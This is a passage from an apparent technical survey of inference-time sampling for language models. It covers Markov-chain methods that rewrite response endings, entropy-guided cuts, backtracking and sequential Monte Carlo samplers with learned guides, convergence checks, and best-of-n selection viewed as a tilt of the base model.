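A high acceptance rate doesn't show that the chain mixes well, because the chain can accept many small changes near the end and never revise the beginning. Faria and colleagues found many repeats among their accepted translations. They attribute this to cuts near the end of a sentence, where the model has few plausible ways to continue.

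Repeats that come from rejections, by contrast, belong in the sample. In the rare-response example, a chain that redraws the whole response spends half its steps on the rare type in the long run, but accepts only about 0.2% of proposals while there. If the user records a response only after an acceptance, the rare type makes up about 0.2% of the record instead of 50%. QUEST's pseudocode records responses this way, and QAlign's description also returns only accepted ones. But both papers define the chain so that a rejected step repeats the current response, and QAlign's formula for choosing a final answer sums over every step. It's unclear which version their experiments used.

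### When keeping the beginning helps

Rewriting endings can save many drafts if the reward gives credit for partial success. Suppose a response has two halves, and the base model gets each one right with probability 1/100, independently of the other. Complete drafts succeed about once in 10,000 attempts. Suppose also that the reward counts the correct halves, β is close to zero, and the chain cuts at the start or in the middle with equal probability. The chain usually gets one half right first and keeps it until the other is right too. On average it needs about 590 steps to get both right.

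If the reward is 1 only when both halves are right and 0 otherwise, the advantage disappears. The chain can then lose a correct first half without lowering the reward, so it again needs about 10,000 steps. Tasks with a single pass-or-fail check at the end, such as unit tests, have this kind of reward.

Faria and colleagues compared new endings with the single-token edits of earlier Markov chain methods. For one sentence, they generated 25,000 proposals with each method. The single-token edits almost always lowered the reward, while about half of the new endings raised it. They then ran chains of 128 steps with two 7-billion-parameter translation models, in both directions between English and German and between English and Russian. They used a learned metric that estimates translation quality as the reward and a different metric to evaluate the results. The chain gave a better trade-off between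 quality and variety than ordinary sampling in six of the eight combinations of model and direction, but it did worse on longer texts.

A chain of T steps generates about half as many tokens as T independent drafts, because the cut falls, on average, in the middle of the response. But the steps can't run in parallel, because each must wait for the reward model to score the previous proposal. On one GPU, running 128 steps for each of 2,000 source texts took about six hours, while generating 128 independent translations of each took one hour.

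### Conductance and early choices

The number of steps a chain needs depends on how easily it moves between groups of good responses, which is measured by conductance. For a group of responses that holds at most half of the target's probability, conductance is the probability that a chain started from the target distribution restricted to that group leaves it in one step. The chain's conductance is the lowest value for any such group. If one group has a conductance of 0.001, a chain that starts there typically needs hundreds of steps or more to leave it.

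Choices made early in a response create groups of this kind. The first few lines of a proof may commit it to induction or contradiction, and the rest carries out that plan. If the choice occurs at token t* of a response with ℓ tokens, a uniform cut reopens it with probability only about t*/ℓ, which is 2% for a choice at token 20 of 1,000. A chain of 1,024 steps, a length that Faria and Smith used, would reopen that choice about 20 times. Generating the same number of tokens independently would produce about 512 complete drafts, each with a fresh choice, so independent drafts are much more efficient for revising early choices.

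After reopening the choice, the chain must still accept the new response. The new plan gets only one attempt at an ending, while the chain may have improved the current ending over many steps. If the current reward is 1 higher than that of a typical new attempt and β = 0.2, the chain accepts such an attempt with probability exp(−5), or about 0.7%. With a 2% chance of cutting early enough, it changes plan about once in 7,400 steps. The chain should stay in a high-reward group for a long time if the target puts most of its probability there, but it samples badly if other groups have similar probability and it can't reach them.

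Faria and colleagues observed both effects. At low β the chains rejected more proposals and sometimes got stuck on one translation, and the accepted cuts moved towards the end of the sentence. They acknowledge that a chain slows down once it reaches a high-quality region, because it then accepts only minor changes.

Sana, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models*, analysed a related trap. Their chain repeatedly hides one token of a text and lets a model such as BERT fill it in, at a temperature τ. Suppose any one-token change that takes a text out of some group replaces the model's top choice with a token scoring at least Δ lower. They prove that each step then leaves the group with probability at most |V|·exp(−Δ/τ), where |V| is the vocabulary size. If the group also holds at most half of the long-run probability, the mixing time is at least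 exp(Δ/τ)/(4|V|). This lower bound grows exponentially as the temperature falls, but with a vocabulary of 30,000 it exceeds one step only when Δ is more than about 11.7 times τ.

They also found a trap that doesn't depend on this condition. It consists of 100-token texts in which at least 90 tokens are exclamation marks. In all 200 texts they sampled at the edge of this set, at τ = 0.5 and τ = 1, BERT's next step increased the expected number of exclamation marks.

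### Cutting where the model becomes uncertain

Zhou and colleagues try to remove the early-choice bottleneck by cutting the response more often at points where the model has several plausible continuations. They target the power distribution with exponent α. They start from Karan and Du's sampler, which builds a response in blocks and, after adding each block, rewrites endings from uniformly chosen positions.

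Building the response in blocks already gives the sampler more chances to revise early choices, because a uniformly random cut is more likely to fall at or before them while the response is short. With 16 blocks of 192 tokens and ten steps per block, the sampler redraws token 20 about 3.5 times on average, compared with about once if all 160 steps ran on the complete response. But during the early blocks, it can evaluate the choice only by the text written so far.

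To locate decisions, Zhou and colleagues use the entropy of the model's next-token distribution:

h_t = −Σ_v π₀(v|text before t) · log π₀(v|text before t)

The sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and high when many tokens are plausible. It often stays high for several tokens after a decision, so they use only its increases:

J_t = max{0, h_t − h_{t−1}}

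The sampler picks position t as the cut with probability proportional to J_t^c, where c = 4 in most experiments. With c = 4, a position where entropy increases twice as much is 16 times as likely to be picked. If entropy never increases, the sampler picks uniformly.

To test whether these increases mark decisions, they redrew the ending 16 times from each selected position in solutions to mathematics problems. At positions with increases in the top tenth, 63% of the redrawn endings gave distinct final answers, compared with 47% at positions in the bottom tenth. They also asked GPT-5.6 Sol to judge cut positions without telling it which sampler had chosen them. It labelled 19.6% of the entropy cuts as decision points on mathematics problems, against 5.6% of the uniform cuts, and 29.0% against 9.3% on programming problems. By these labels, entropy cuts fall on decision points about three times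 as often as uniform cuts, though most still do not.

Because the cut probabilities now depend on the response, the acceptance rule needs a correction. Write q(t|y) for the probability of cutting response y at t, and g(e|s) for the probability that the model writing the endings produces e after s. The chain accepts y′ with probability

min{1, [π₀(y′)/π₀(y)]^α · q(t|y′)/q(t|y) · g(e|s)/g(e′|s)}

The middle factor plays the same part as QAlign's length ratio, but it measures length by the amount of decision-making in a response instead of by its tokens. The entropy increase at the cut depends only on the shared beginning, so it is the same in both responses and cancels, leaving the sum of all the J^c in y divided by the sum in y′. If the sums are 12 and 15, the factor is 0.8.

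The last factor doesn't cancel against the target as it does in QAlign, because the endings come from a low-temperature version of the base model. The same kind of cut would work for a reward tilt with endings from the base model itself, with acceptance probability min{1, exp((r(y′) − r(y))/β) · q(t|y′)/q(t|y)}. But computing the entropy requires token probabilities, so the method would no longer work with an API that returns only text.

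The chain is guaranteed to converge eventually only if it can reach every response. The rule gives zero probability to positions where entropy doesn't rise, which could make some responses unreachable. Zhou and colleagues note that adding a small constant to every position's weight solves the problem.

### The mixing theorem

To compare the two ways of cutting, Zhou and colleagues model responses as paths through a tree. At most positions only one next token is possible, but at k branch points the path splits. Let T be the length of a response and b the position of the first branch point. The theorem makes four assumptions:

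- The target gives every complete path nearly the same probability, within a factor of e^η of uniform.
- From any point, the model that writes the endings gives each ending at least e^(−η) times its probability under uniform sampling of paths.
- Entropy rises by the same amount at every branch point and nowhere else.
- The subtrees below a branch point all have the same shape, so every path has its k branch points at the same positions.

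The theorem also treats the response as a single block. Under these conditions, entropy cuts bring the chain within total variation distance ε of the target in at most about

e^(2η) · k · log(1/ε)

steps from any starting point. With uniform cuts, the number of steps grows at least in proportion to T/b, provided that b is at most T/2. For example, take η = 0, T = 3,000, k = 10, b = 10 and ε = 0.01. Entropy cuts need at most 47 steps, and uniform cuts need at least 202.

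The proof for entropy cuts uses the same argument as for independent drafts. With probability 1/k, the sampler cuts at the first branch point and redraws every decision. Under the assumptions, a response's target probability is at most e^(2η) times its probability as a new draft. Each step therefore has probability at least e^(−2η)/k of being equivalent to a perfect draw from the target. With uniform cuts, the sampler redraws the first decision with probability only b/T, so the chain tends to stay in the branch where it started.

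The theorem also has a limitation that the paper doesn't discuss. A sampler that redrew the whole response at every step would remake the first decision every time, so it would need only about e^(2η)·log(1/ε) steps, which is k times fewer. When η = 0, the model that writes the endings already samples from the target, so its first draft is an exact sample. The theorem shows that entropy cuts can beat uniform cuts, but only in a setting where redrawing the whole response beats both. Rewriting endings is useful when good responses are rare among complete drafts, and the near-uniform assumptions exclude that case.

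### Accuracy with entropy cuts

Zhou and colleagues tested the method with five models of up to 8 billion parameters on MATH500 (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and AIME26 (30 problems from the 2026 AIME competition). They set α = 4, or 5 for HumanEval, and ran ten steps per block. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with uniform cuts, then with entropy cuts.

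| Model | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond | AIME26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.4 → 71.9 | 66.8 → 68.9 | 29.4 → 30.2 | 8.2 → 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 73.1 → 79.0 | 59.8 → 59.9 | 32.4 → 34.1 | 9.5 → 13.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 79.5 → 80.2 | 75.8 → 79.3 | 38.8 → 40.0 | 9.5 → 10.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 49.1 → 49.7 | 64.9 → 65.6 | 31.8 → 32.8 | 2.9 → 3.1 |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 68.7 → 68.8 | 67.9 → 68.4 | 32.0 → 33.3 | 8.0 → 8.7 |

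Entropy cuts scored higher in all 20 comparisons, but many of the differences were small. The paper tests six of them (two models on three benchmarks) for statistical significance. Only the differences for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500 and Qwen3-8B-Base on HumanEval were significant at the 5% level. In the runs used for these tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored lower on HumanEval with entropy cuts (58.7% against 60.3%).

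Low-temperature sampling, which doesn't require a Markov chain, provides much of the gain over ordinary sampling. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B scored 35.9% with ordinary sampling, 62.3% with low-temperature sampling, and 71.9% with entropy cuts. The abstract also includes a claim of improvement over models trained with reinforcement learning, but the results include no direct comparison with such a model.

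The paper also compares entropy cuts with best-of-n at an equal token budget. For each question, the researchers counted every token the chain had generated, including those in rejected proposals. They then drew independent responses until they reached that total and kept the one with the highest average log-probability per token.

| Model and benchmark | Best-of-n, ordinary drafts | Best-of-n, low-temperature drafts | Entropy cuts |
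|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 75.7 | 74.4 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 49.1 | 61.0 | 58.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME26 | 10.4 | 4.1 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH500 | 78.2 | 74.4 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, HumanEval | 68.4 | 74.7 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, AIME26 | 9.7 | 3.1 | 9.9 |

Entropy cuts beat best-of-n with ordinary drafts in all six settings, and the difference was significant in the four that don't involve AIME26. They beat best-of-n with low-temperature drafts significantly in five settings and scored lower in the sixth, though not significantly.

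The rule for choosing the best draft may explain part of this advantage. The power distribution depends on the total log-probability of a response, while best-of-n selected drafts by their average log-probability per token. For low-temperature drafts, this selection sometimes did worse than no selection. On AIME26, a single low-temperature response from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was correct 6.2% of the time, against 4.1% for the selected one. Neither method used a learned reward model, so the comparison provides little evidence about best-of-n with one.

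### Checking whether a chain has converged

Higher accuracy doesn't show that a chain has reached its target, because a chain can improve its answers long before it samples them in the right proportions. Statisticians use several other checks. They run chains from different starting points and see whether the results agree. They measure autocorrelation, the correlation between samples a given number of steps apart. And they convert it into an effective sample size, the number of independent draws that would estimate an average equally well:

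effective sample size = T / (1 + 2·(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …))

Here T is the number of steps and ρ_j is the correlation between samples j steps apart. If the correlation is 0.9 after one step, 0.81 after two, and so on, 1,024 steps are equivalent to only about 54 independent draws.

None of the three papers on rewriting endings reports any of these checks. Faria and colleagues plot the number of acceptances, the positions of accepted cuts, and the average reward by number of steps. The average reward was still rising with more steps, so the low-reward start still affected the sample or the chain was still improving. In a toy test with GPT-2, where the reward depended only on a summary's length, the chain matched the target's distribution of rewards better than ordinary sampling or reweighted drafts did. This is direct evidence of accuracy, but on a much easier problem than translation. Faria and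 colleagues suggest running parallel chains to get more varied beginnings.

Faria and Smith mention effective sample size only to explain that shared beginnings limit how fast the chain explores. Zhou and colleagues show that entropy cuts produce responses with higher log-probability than uniform cuts. Faster convergence would have this effect, but the result doesn't show how much error remains, because nobody knows the target's distribution of log-probabilities. Zhou and colleagues also show that accuracy improves little beyond ten steps per block, which could equally mean that the chain has converged or that it is stuck.

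Agreement between several chains can also be misleading. If the base model opens with the same plan 99% of the time, four chains will probably all start with that plan and agree with one another, even if a different plan is more likely under the target distribution. Starting the chains from deliberately different texts is a stronger test. Sana and colleagues started pairs of chains from unrelated passages and updated both at the same positions, coordinating the random choices so that the two texts would match as often as possible. They then counted the steps until the texts became identical. With the masked model RoBERTa-base, this happened quickly only above a temperature of roughly 1.5 to 2. At lower temperatures, pairs could still differ after 10,000 steps.

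## Samplers guided by estimates on partial responses

A chain that rewrites endings can evaluate an early choice only after generating the rest of the response. A guide allows earlier evaluation by estimating, from the text so far, how high a reward the finished response is likely to get. With a perfect guide, a sampler could draw from π_β one token at a time. Finding a perfect guide requires too much computation for realistic rewards, so practical methods use an approximate guide and then correct for its errors.

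### The ideal guide

For a prefix s, the ideal guide is

V*(s) = average of exp(r(x,y)/β) over the base model's completions of s

This is the look-ahead factor in the tilted distribution's next-token probability. Researchers also call it a value function or a twist function. It equals Z for the empty prefix and exp(r/β) for a complete response. In between, each value is the average of the values one token later:

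V*(s) = Σ_v π₀(v|s) · V*(sv)

where sv is the prefix s followed by the token v.

A sampler with this guide picks token v with probability π₀(v|s)·V*(sv)/V*(s). In the product of these probabilities over a whole response, each intermediate value cancels because it appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. Only the last value, exp(r/β), and the first, Z, remain, so the product is π₀(y)·exp(r/β)/Z, the tilted distribution.

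In the earlier two-token example, where "ad" has weight 9 and the other responses have weight 1, V* is 5 for "a" and 1 for "b". With these values, the sampler starts with "a" 77% of the time, as before, and then picks "d" with probability 0.5 × 9/5 = 90%.

With the guide, a sampler can avoid drawing exponentially many independent drafts. If tilting at most doubles the probability of any next token, rejection sampling at each step needs about two proposals per token. Rejection sampling on complete drafts can require about 2^T drafts for a response of T tokens, because the response can be 2^T times as likely under the target as under the base model.

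The usual way to get an approximate guide V̂ is to generate many responses with the base model and train a network to predict each response's exp(r/β) from its prefixes.

### How small errors multiply

With an approximate guide, the sampler has to divide by

N(s) = Σ_v π₀(v|s) · V̂(sv)

and N(s) generally differs from V̂(s). The values no longer cancel, and the probability of a complete response becomes

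π₀(y) · V̂(y)/V̂(∅) · Π_s [V̂(s)/N(s)]

where ∅ is the empty prefix and the product runs over all the prefixes of y, from the empty one to the one that lacks only the last token. If V̂ is exact for complete responses, everything before the product is proportional to the target. The product is the error. If each of 1,000 factors is 1% too high, the response is about 21,000 times too likely relative to one whose factors are all correct.

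*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* gives an example in which each token from the base model is *a*, *b* or *c* with equal probability, and the target excludes every response containing *c*. The guide is exact except that it overestimates prefixes ending in *a*. If the overestimate is 10%, the sampler writes *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Its total variation distance from the target is about 0.19 for responses of 100 tokens, 0.55 for 1,000 tokens and 0.98 for 10,000.

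In another example from the same paper, the guide's information comes one token late. The tokens are 0 and 1, the base model picks them equally often, and each 1 multiplies the weight of the response by e. Each token is therefore 1 with probability about 73% under the target distribution. The guide gives each prefix the correct value for the prefix without its last token, so both candidates for the next token get the same value. The sampler then behaves exactly like the base model, although the guide's value one step later would show whether the choice was good.

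Errors don't multiply if V̂(s) = N(s) for every prefix, because V̂ is then the ideal guide for a slightly different reward. Training a network to predict final rewards does not enforce this condition.

### A random walk that can delete tokens

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* corrects the errors by letting the sampler go back. Its algorithm, VGB, treats all possible prefixes as a tree and walks between neighbouring ones. At a prefix s, the possible moves have these weights:

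- V̂(s) for deleting the last token
- π₀(v|s)·V̂(sv) for adding the token v

At each step, the walk stays where it is with probability ½. Otherwise it picks a move with probability proportional to that move's weight. It can't delete from the empty prefix, and at a complete response it can only delete. If the walk moved at every step, it would alternate between even and odd lengths and never settle into a fixed distribution.

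If the guide overestimates a prefix, the walk enters it too often but is also more likely to leave it on each move. Suppose V̂(s) = 2, but the average value one token later is 0.5. The walk then deletes the last token in 2/2.5 = 80% of its moves from s. In the late-guide example, away from the two ends of the response, the walk deletes the last token in 65% of its moves from prefixes ending in 0 and 41% of its moves from prefixes ending in 1.

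The walk has the right long-run distribution because, at each prefix, it chooses among links in proportion to their weights. The link between s and sv has weight π₀(sv)·V̂(sv), where π₀(sv) is the probability that a base-model response begins with sv. Multiplying the weight of each move from s by π₀(s) gives the weight of the link it crosses, which is the same from both ends. Such a walk visits each prefix in proportion to the total weight of its links. A complete response y has only one link, so the walk visits it in proportion to π₀(y)·V̂(y).

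If the sampler uses the actual reward for complete responses, so that V̂(y) = exp(r/β), the walk visits them in exactly the target's proportions, even if the guide is wrong at every earlier prefix. This is easy when r is a reward model's score, because the sampler can compute it. If V̂(y) is only an estimate, running the walk longer does not remove its error.

VGB generalises a random walk that Sinclair and Jerrum introduced in 1989 for problems such as finding solutions to logical formulas. In their setting, the base distribution is uniform, the reward is pass or fail, and the guide estimates how many valid solutions extend a partial one. They showed that approximate counts are enough to sample nearly uniformly. Earlier methods only extended partial solutions, without backtracking, and amplified errors in the counts.

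### What the walk guarantees

The main theorem assumes that V̂ is exact for complete responses and within a factor of 1+ε of V* for every other prefix. Up to logarithmic factors, the walk then needs about

T² · (1+ε)⁴ · log(1/δ)

moves to come within total variation distance δ of the target, counting only runs that end at a complete response. With ε = 1, the guide can be wrong by a factor of two everywhere, and this multiplies the bound by only 16 at any length.

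A run may end at an incomplete response. The theorem guarantees a complete one with probability at least 1/(8(1+ε)T), so the user may have to repeat the run on the order of T times, raising the total to about T³. Making the walk pause longer at complete responses brings the total back to about T².

The walk is slow even with a perfect guide, V̂(s) = N(s). Half of its moves are then deletions, so the length of the text drifts up and down at random. Reaching length T takes on the order of T² moves, or about a million for 1,000 tokens, whereas token-by-token sampling with the same guide takes 1,000 steps.

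A trained guide is unlikely to be accurate at every prefix. A second theorem therefore requires only that the errors V̂/V* and V*/V̂ be bounded on average over prefixes from the target distribution. It also doesn't need exact final rewards, but its guarantee is much weaker. Outside a set of responses with a share δ of the target's probability, every response appears at least δ/(48T(1+ε)²) times as often as it should. With T = 100, ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, this allows a response to be 192,000 times too rare. The bound on the number of moves also grows as T⁵.

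The paper also shows that several more natural conditions aren't enough for any sampler to be efficient, including a bound on the guide's average relative error over base-model responses. Guides are usually trained on base-model responses, so a low training error doesn't show that either theorem applies.

### Experiments with backtracking

The experiments compare VGB mainly with token-by-token sampling that uses the same guide but never backtracks. All the rewards are pass or fail. On the a, b, c problem with a trained guide, VGB came closer to the target in KL divergence, and its advantage grew with length.

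Another test used a small transformer trained on balanced brackets, where square brackets were four times as common as round ones. The researchers gave it an unusual opening of 16 round brackets and trained a guide on 10,000 completions. They compared VGB with methods that generate several candidate blocks and choose among them, trying many block sizes and numbers of candidates. None of these settings beat VGB on both accuracy and variety.

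Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a small language model, had to write valid test cases for a Python function. VGB matched the target's distribution of test-case lengths better than the other method did, with an error of 69.8 against 92.2 (each with a standard error of about 7 or 8). The two methods were about equal on the types of object in the test cases and on the share of test cases that were distinct (37.4% against 37.0%).

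The same model also generated 32-token sentences without the letter "e". Here the guide needed no training, because it was zero for any prefix containing an "e" and otherwise depended only on the number of tokens left. The standard method for such constraints blocks forbidden tokens as they come up, which can leave a sentence with only awkward continuations. VGB's sentences had higher probability under a larger model than that method's sentences, and GPT-4o-mini more often judged VGB's to be more coherent.

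The tested implementation stops as soon as it reaches a complete response, so these tests don't measure how well the theorem's algorithm works. The researchers acknowledge that stopping then can bias the output. VGB generally used more computation than token-by-token sampling. None of the tests used a reward model trained on human preferences.

### Many partial responses in parallel

Sequential Monte Carlo corrects the guide's errors by developing many partial responses at once and copying the promising ones. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, applied a version with a learned guide to language models. It keeps K partial responses, called particles, and repeats three operations:

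1. It extends each particle s by a token v from a proposal distribution q.
2. It gives the new prefix the weight [π₀(v|s)/q(v|s)] · V̂(sv)/V̂(s).
3. It draws K particles from the current ones with replacement, in proportion to their weights.

At the last token, the actual exp(r/β) replaces V̂(sv), and the sampler returns one particle drawn in proportion to the final weights.

Suppose four particles have weights 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2. Resampling produces an average of two copies of the last particle and half a copy of each of the first two. It can therefore eliminate a good response whose opening the guide underestimates, and after many rounds all the particles may share the same opening. If the proposal is the base model and there is no resampling, the guide's values cancel, each response has a total weight of exp(r/β), and the method is soft best-of-n.

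The token-by-token guided sampler is a better proposal. The weight before the last token is then N(s)/V̂(s), the inverse of the factor that made this sampler's errors multiply. As in VGB, errors in the guide don't change the limiting distribution because the actual final reward is used, but they increase the number of particles needed to approach it.

Zhao and colleagues train the guide contrastively, raising V̂ on prefixes of responses from the target and lowering it on prefixes that the current guide makes more likely. When exact target responses aren't available, they use weighted samples instead.

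In one test, a 33-million-parameter story model had to produce stories that a classifier rated as more than 99% likely to be toxic. Rejection sampling could need hundreds of thousands of drafts. Guided resampling eventually came close to the target with the base model as the proposal. Switching to the guided proposal reduced the number of particles needed by orders of magnitude, and resampling then made no visible difference.

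### Measuring the distance from the target

The same method can measure how far any sampler is from π_β, which convergence checks for Markov chains cannot do reliably. Without resampling, Ẑ is the average weight of K base-model drafts, and it is an unbiased estimate of Z. Because the logarithm is concave, the average of log Ẑ is at most log Z. Replacing one of the drafts with an exact sample from π_β gives an upper bound, since the average of log Ẑ is then at least log Z.

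The bounds below are for the rare-response example, where the base model produces a response type of weight 1,000 with probability 0.001. In this example, log Z is 0.693.

| Drafts | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007 | 3.456 |
| 100 | 0.231 | 1.345 |
| 10,000 | 0.680 | 0.705 |

The gap between the bounds is at least the sum of the KL divergences, in both directions, between the sampler's output and the target. For soft best-of-n with 100 drafts, the gap is 1.11 and the sum is 0.97. Zhao and colleagues prove the same relation for sequential Monte Carlo, where the exact sample must be kept at every resampling step.

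The exact sample is essential because it can reveal responses missing from the pool of drafts. One exact sample isn't always enough, since in this example it belongs to the common type half the time.

Exact samples are available for some targets. If the weight is a probability, it can't exceed 1, so rejection sampling works. If the task is to fill in text before a given ending, the base model can write a complete text, and the opening is an exact sample given the ending the model wrote. Neither method applies to an ordinary reward model with no known maximum, so only the lower bound is available.

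A fine-tuned model q can report the probability of any response, so an estimate of log Z also gives its distance from the target:

KL(q‖π_β) = E_q[ log( q(y) / (π₀(y)·exp(r/β)) ) ] + log Z

Estimating the reverse divergence, KL(π_β‖q), also requires samples from the target. This divergence is large when q rarely produces responses that are common under the target, a case where KL(q‖π_β) can stay small.

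Zhao and colleagues used these measures to compare their guided proposal with models fine-tuned by PPO and by distributional policy gradient (DPG). PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, minimises KL(q‖π_β), while DPG minimises KL(π_β‖q). Each cell shows KL(q‖π_β), then KL(π_β‖q), for single responses.

| Method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Filling in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide trained by contrast | 1.11 / 1.07 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.93 / 8.87 |
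| DPG | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 13.27 / 4.90 |
| PPO | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 19.37 / 14.07 |

On toxic stories, PPO had the lowest divergence in the direction it minimises and the highest in the other, as expected if it misses some of the target's responses. On reviews, the guided proposal was closest to the target in both directions, though PPO's results varied widely between runs. On filling in text, DPG was closest; unlike PPO, it could learn from exact samples on this task.

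These older results from the small story model and GPT-2 Medium show that researchers can measure a fine-tuned model's distance from π_β, but they provide little evidence of how close current reinforcement learning comes to it.

### How accurate the guide has to be

Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, measure a guide's quality by its Bellman error, the mismatch between V̂(s) and N(s). They assume that V̂(s)/N(s) and its inverse are at most 1+ε at every prefix, and that V̂ changes by at most a factor of L from one step to the next, where a step can be a token or a whole sentence.

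The lower bound covers samplers that can only draw next steps from the base model and query the guide. To come within total variation distance 1/3 of the target on every problem that meets these assumptions, such a sampler needs time at least proportional to (1+ε)^(2T/3). For T = 100, this factor is 1.9 when ε = 0.01, about 570 when ε = 0.1, and about 5 × 10¹¹ when ε = 0.5. To avoid exponential growth in the worst case, the Bellman error must therefore shrink in proportion to 1/T.

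When the error is that small, sequential Monte Carlo with base-model proposals needs only polynomial time. For total variation error δ, a sufficient number of particles is

L⁶ · T · (1+ε)^(6(T−1)) / (2δ)

With L = 2, T = 100 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives 32,000 particles for a perfect guide and about 12 million for ε = 0.01. These are upper bounds, so fewer may be enough in practice.

Zhu and Lu also analyse the guided sampler that follows a single path without correction. They prove that its total variation error is at most 2Tε and conclude that the sampler gives no meaningful improvement once ε reaches 1/(2T). An upper bound can't establish this, because the actual error may be much smaller. In the a, b, c example with the 10% overestimate, the Bellman error is about 5% on prefixes without a c. For 100 tokens the bound is 10, although total variation never exceeds 1, and the actual distance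 is about 0.19.

To remove the remaining error, they use complete guided responses as Metropolis–Hastings proposals. At each step, the sampler draws a pool of candidates from the base model, picks one in proportion to V̂, and records the pool's average value. It uses these averages to calculate an exact acceptance probability. The required time grows with log(1/δ), while the bound for sequential Monte Carlo grows with 1/δ. However, the proof uses on the order of T² candidates per step, about 10,000 for a 100-step response.

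VGB's condition is less demanding than the requirement on Bellman error. VGB allows the guide to be wrong by a constant factor at any length, and a Bellman error proportional to 1/T is enough to keep V̂ within a constant factor of V*. The late guide has a much larger Bellman error at every step, but it is never wrong by more than a factor of two, so VGB can still use it in polynomial time. VGB's condition does exclude guides whose errors accumulate too far. A Bellman error of ε at every step can move V̂ away from V* by a factor of (1+ε)^T, and the lower bound comes from problems where this happens. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* leaves open whether sequential Monte Carlo can match VGB's guarantee.

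### Estimating the guide with rollouts

A sampler can estimate V* afresh for each prompt instead of training a guide. *ETS* (energy-guided test-time scaling; Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with rollouts, which are trial completions of a partial response. The method divides a response into I blocks. For each block, the base model writes M candidates and then K rollouts from each. The sampler estimates each candidate's value as the average of exp(r/β) over its rollouts, then picks one candidate with probability proportional to that estimate. With I = 1 and β close to zero, this is best-of-n.

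If rewards are bounded, the total variation error is at most of order

I/√M + I/√K

up to logarithmic factors. The hidden constants grow exponentially with the largest reward divided by β. The bound also grows with the number of blocks, but Li and colleagues caution that this doesn't make one block the best choice, because the proof assumes the same estimation error at every step.

A faster version, ETS-IS, generates the rollouts with a smaller model and multiplies each one's weight by its probability under the base model divided by its probability under the small model. This keeps the estimate unbiased, but the estimate's error bound grows with the largest possible ratio, which can be very large for long completions because the ratio is a product over tokens.

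In the experiments, a rollout earned a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the majority among the sampled completions and 0 otherwise, so no learned reward model was used. The table shows accuracy averaged over MATH500 and GSM8K (mathematics), GPQA (science) and HumanEval (programming), and time relative to one ordinary response. GRPO is a policy-gradient method.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Time | Qwen3-8B | Time |
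|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 44.0% | 1× | 60.6% | 1× |
| Best-of-n | 51.7% | 3.5× | 66.3% | 5.2× |
| ETS | 54.8% | 7.2× | 69.3% | 7.4× |
| ETS-IS | – | – | 66.5% | 5.3× |
| GRPO | 48.1% | 1× | 66.0% | 1× |

ETS had the highest average accuracy with both models but took longer than best-of-n. ETS-IS took about as long as best-of-n and scored almost the same. However, a separate plot for Qwen3-8B on HumanEval shows ETS ahead of the other sampling methods at similar times. The table reports each method's best accuracy within a time limit, which may overstate the accuracy of methods with more settings to tune.

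It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from sampling closer to a tilted distribution. The convergence proof assumes a fixed reward, but here the reward depends on which completions the sampler draws. Li and colleagues recommend K = 3, and three pass-or-fail rollouts can give only four estimates of a candidate's value. The main comparison also lacks a simple majority vote over independent responses, which would show how much voting alone contributes.

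## Best-of-n selection as a different tilt of the base model

The samplers described so far are designed to sample from π_β. Best-of-n, which returns the highest-scoring of n drafts, samples from a different tilt of the base model. In effect, it rewards a response for its rank among the base model's responses instead of for its score.

### The distribution of the winner

Let F(r(y)) be the share of base-model responses that score lower than y. Suppose that no two responses have the same reward, and that each response is so rare that the n drafts are all different. For y to win, one draft must be y and the other n−1 must score lower. A given draft is y with probability π₀(y), and the others all score lower with probability F(r(y))^(n−1). Any of the n drafts can be the winner, so

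P(y wins) = π₀(y) · n · F(r(y))^(n−1)

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) uses this formula to place best-of-n and reinforcement learning in one family of methods, which multiply the base probability by a non-decreasing function of the reward. The function is exp(r/β) for the tilted distribution and F^(n−1) for best-of-n.

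Since F^(n−1) = exp((n−1)·log F), best-of-n is a tilted distribution with reward log F and strength n−1. F is uniform between 0 and 1 under the base model, so the partition function, which is the average of F^(n−1), equals 1/n. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2025) points out that best-of-n is therefore the exact optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, with reward log F and β = 1/(n−1).

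The reward log F rises more steeply at low percentiles than at high ones. Moving a response from the 1st percentile to the median raises log F by 3.9, while moving it from the median to the top adds only 0.69. Best-of-n therefore does more to avoid bad responses than to find exceptional ones.

The formula has to change if the same response can turn up twice among the drafts. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact version:

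P(y wins) = F≤(y)^n − F(r(y))^n

Here F≤(y) is the share of base-model responses that score no higher than y. The first term is the probability that no draft scores higher than y, and the second is the probability that every draft scores lower than y.

### Ranks, a cap and a moving target

Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the rewards, so cubing every reward or raising the top reward from 10 to 1,000 does not change its output. Either change can greatly alter the output under π_β.

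Like any rule that picks one of n independent drafts, best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely as it was under the base model, whereas the tilted distribution has no such general cap.

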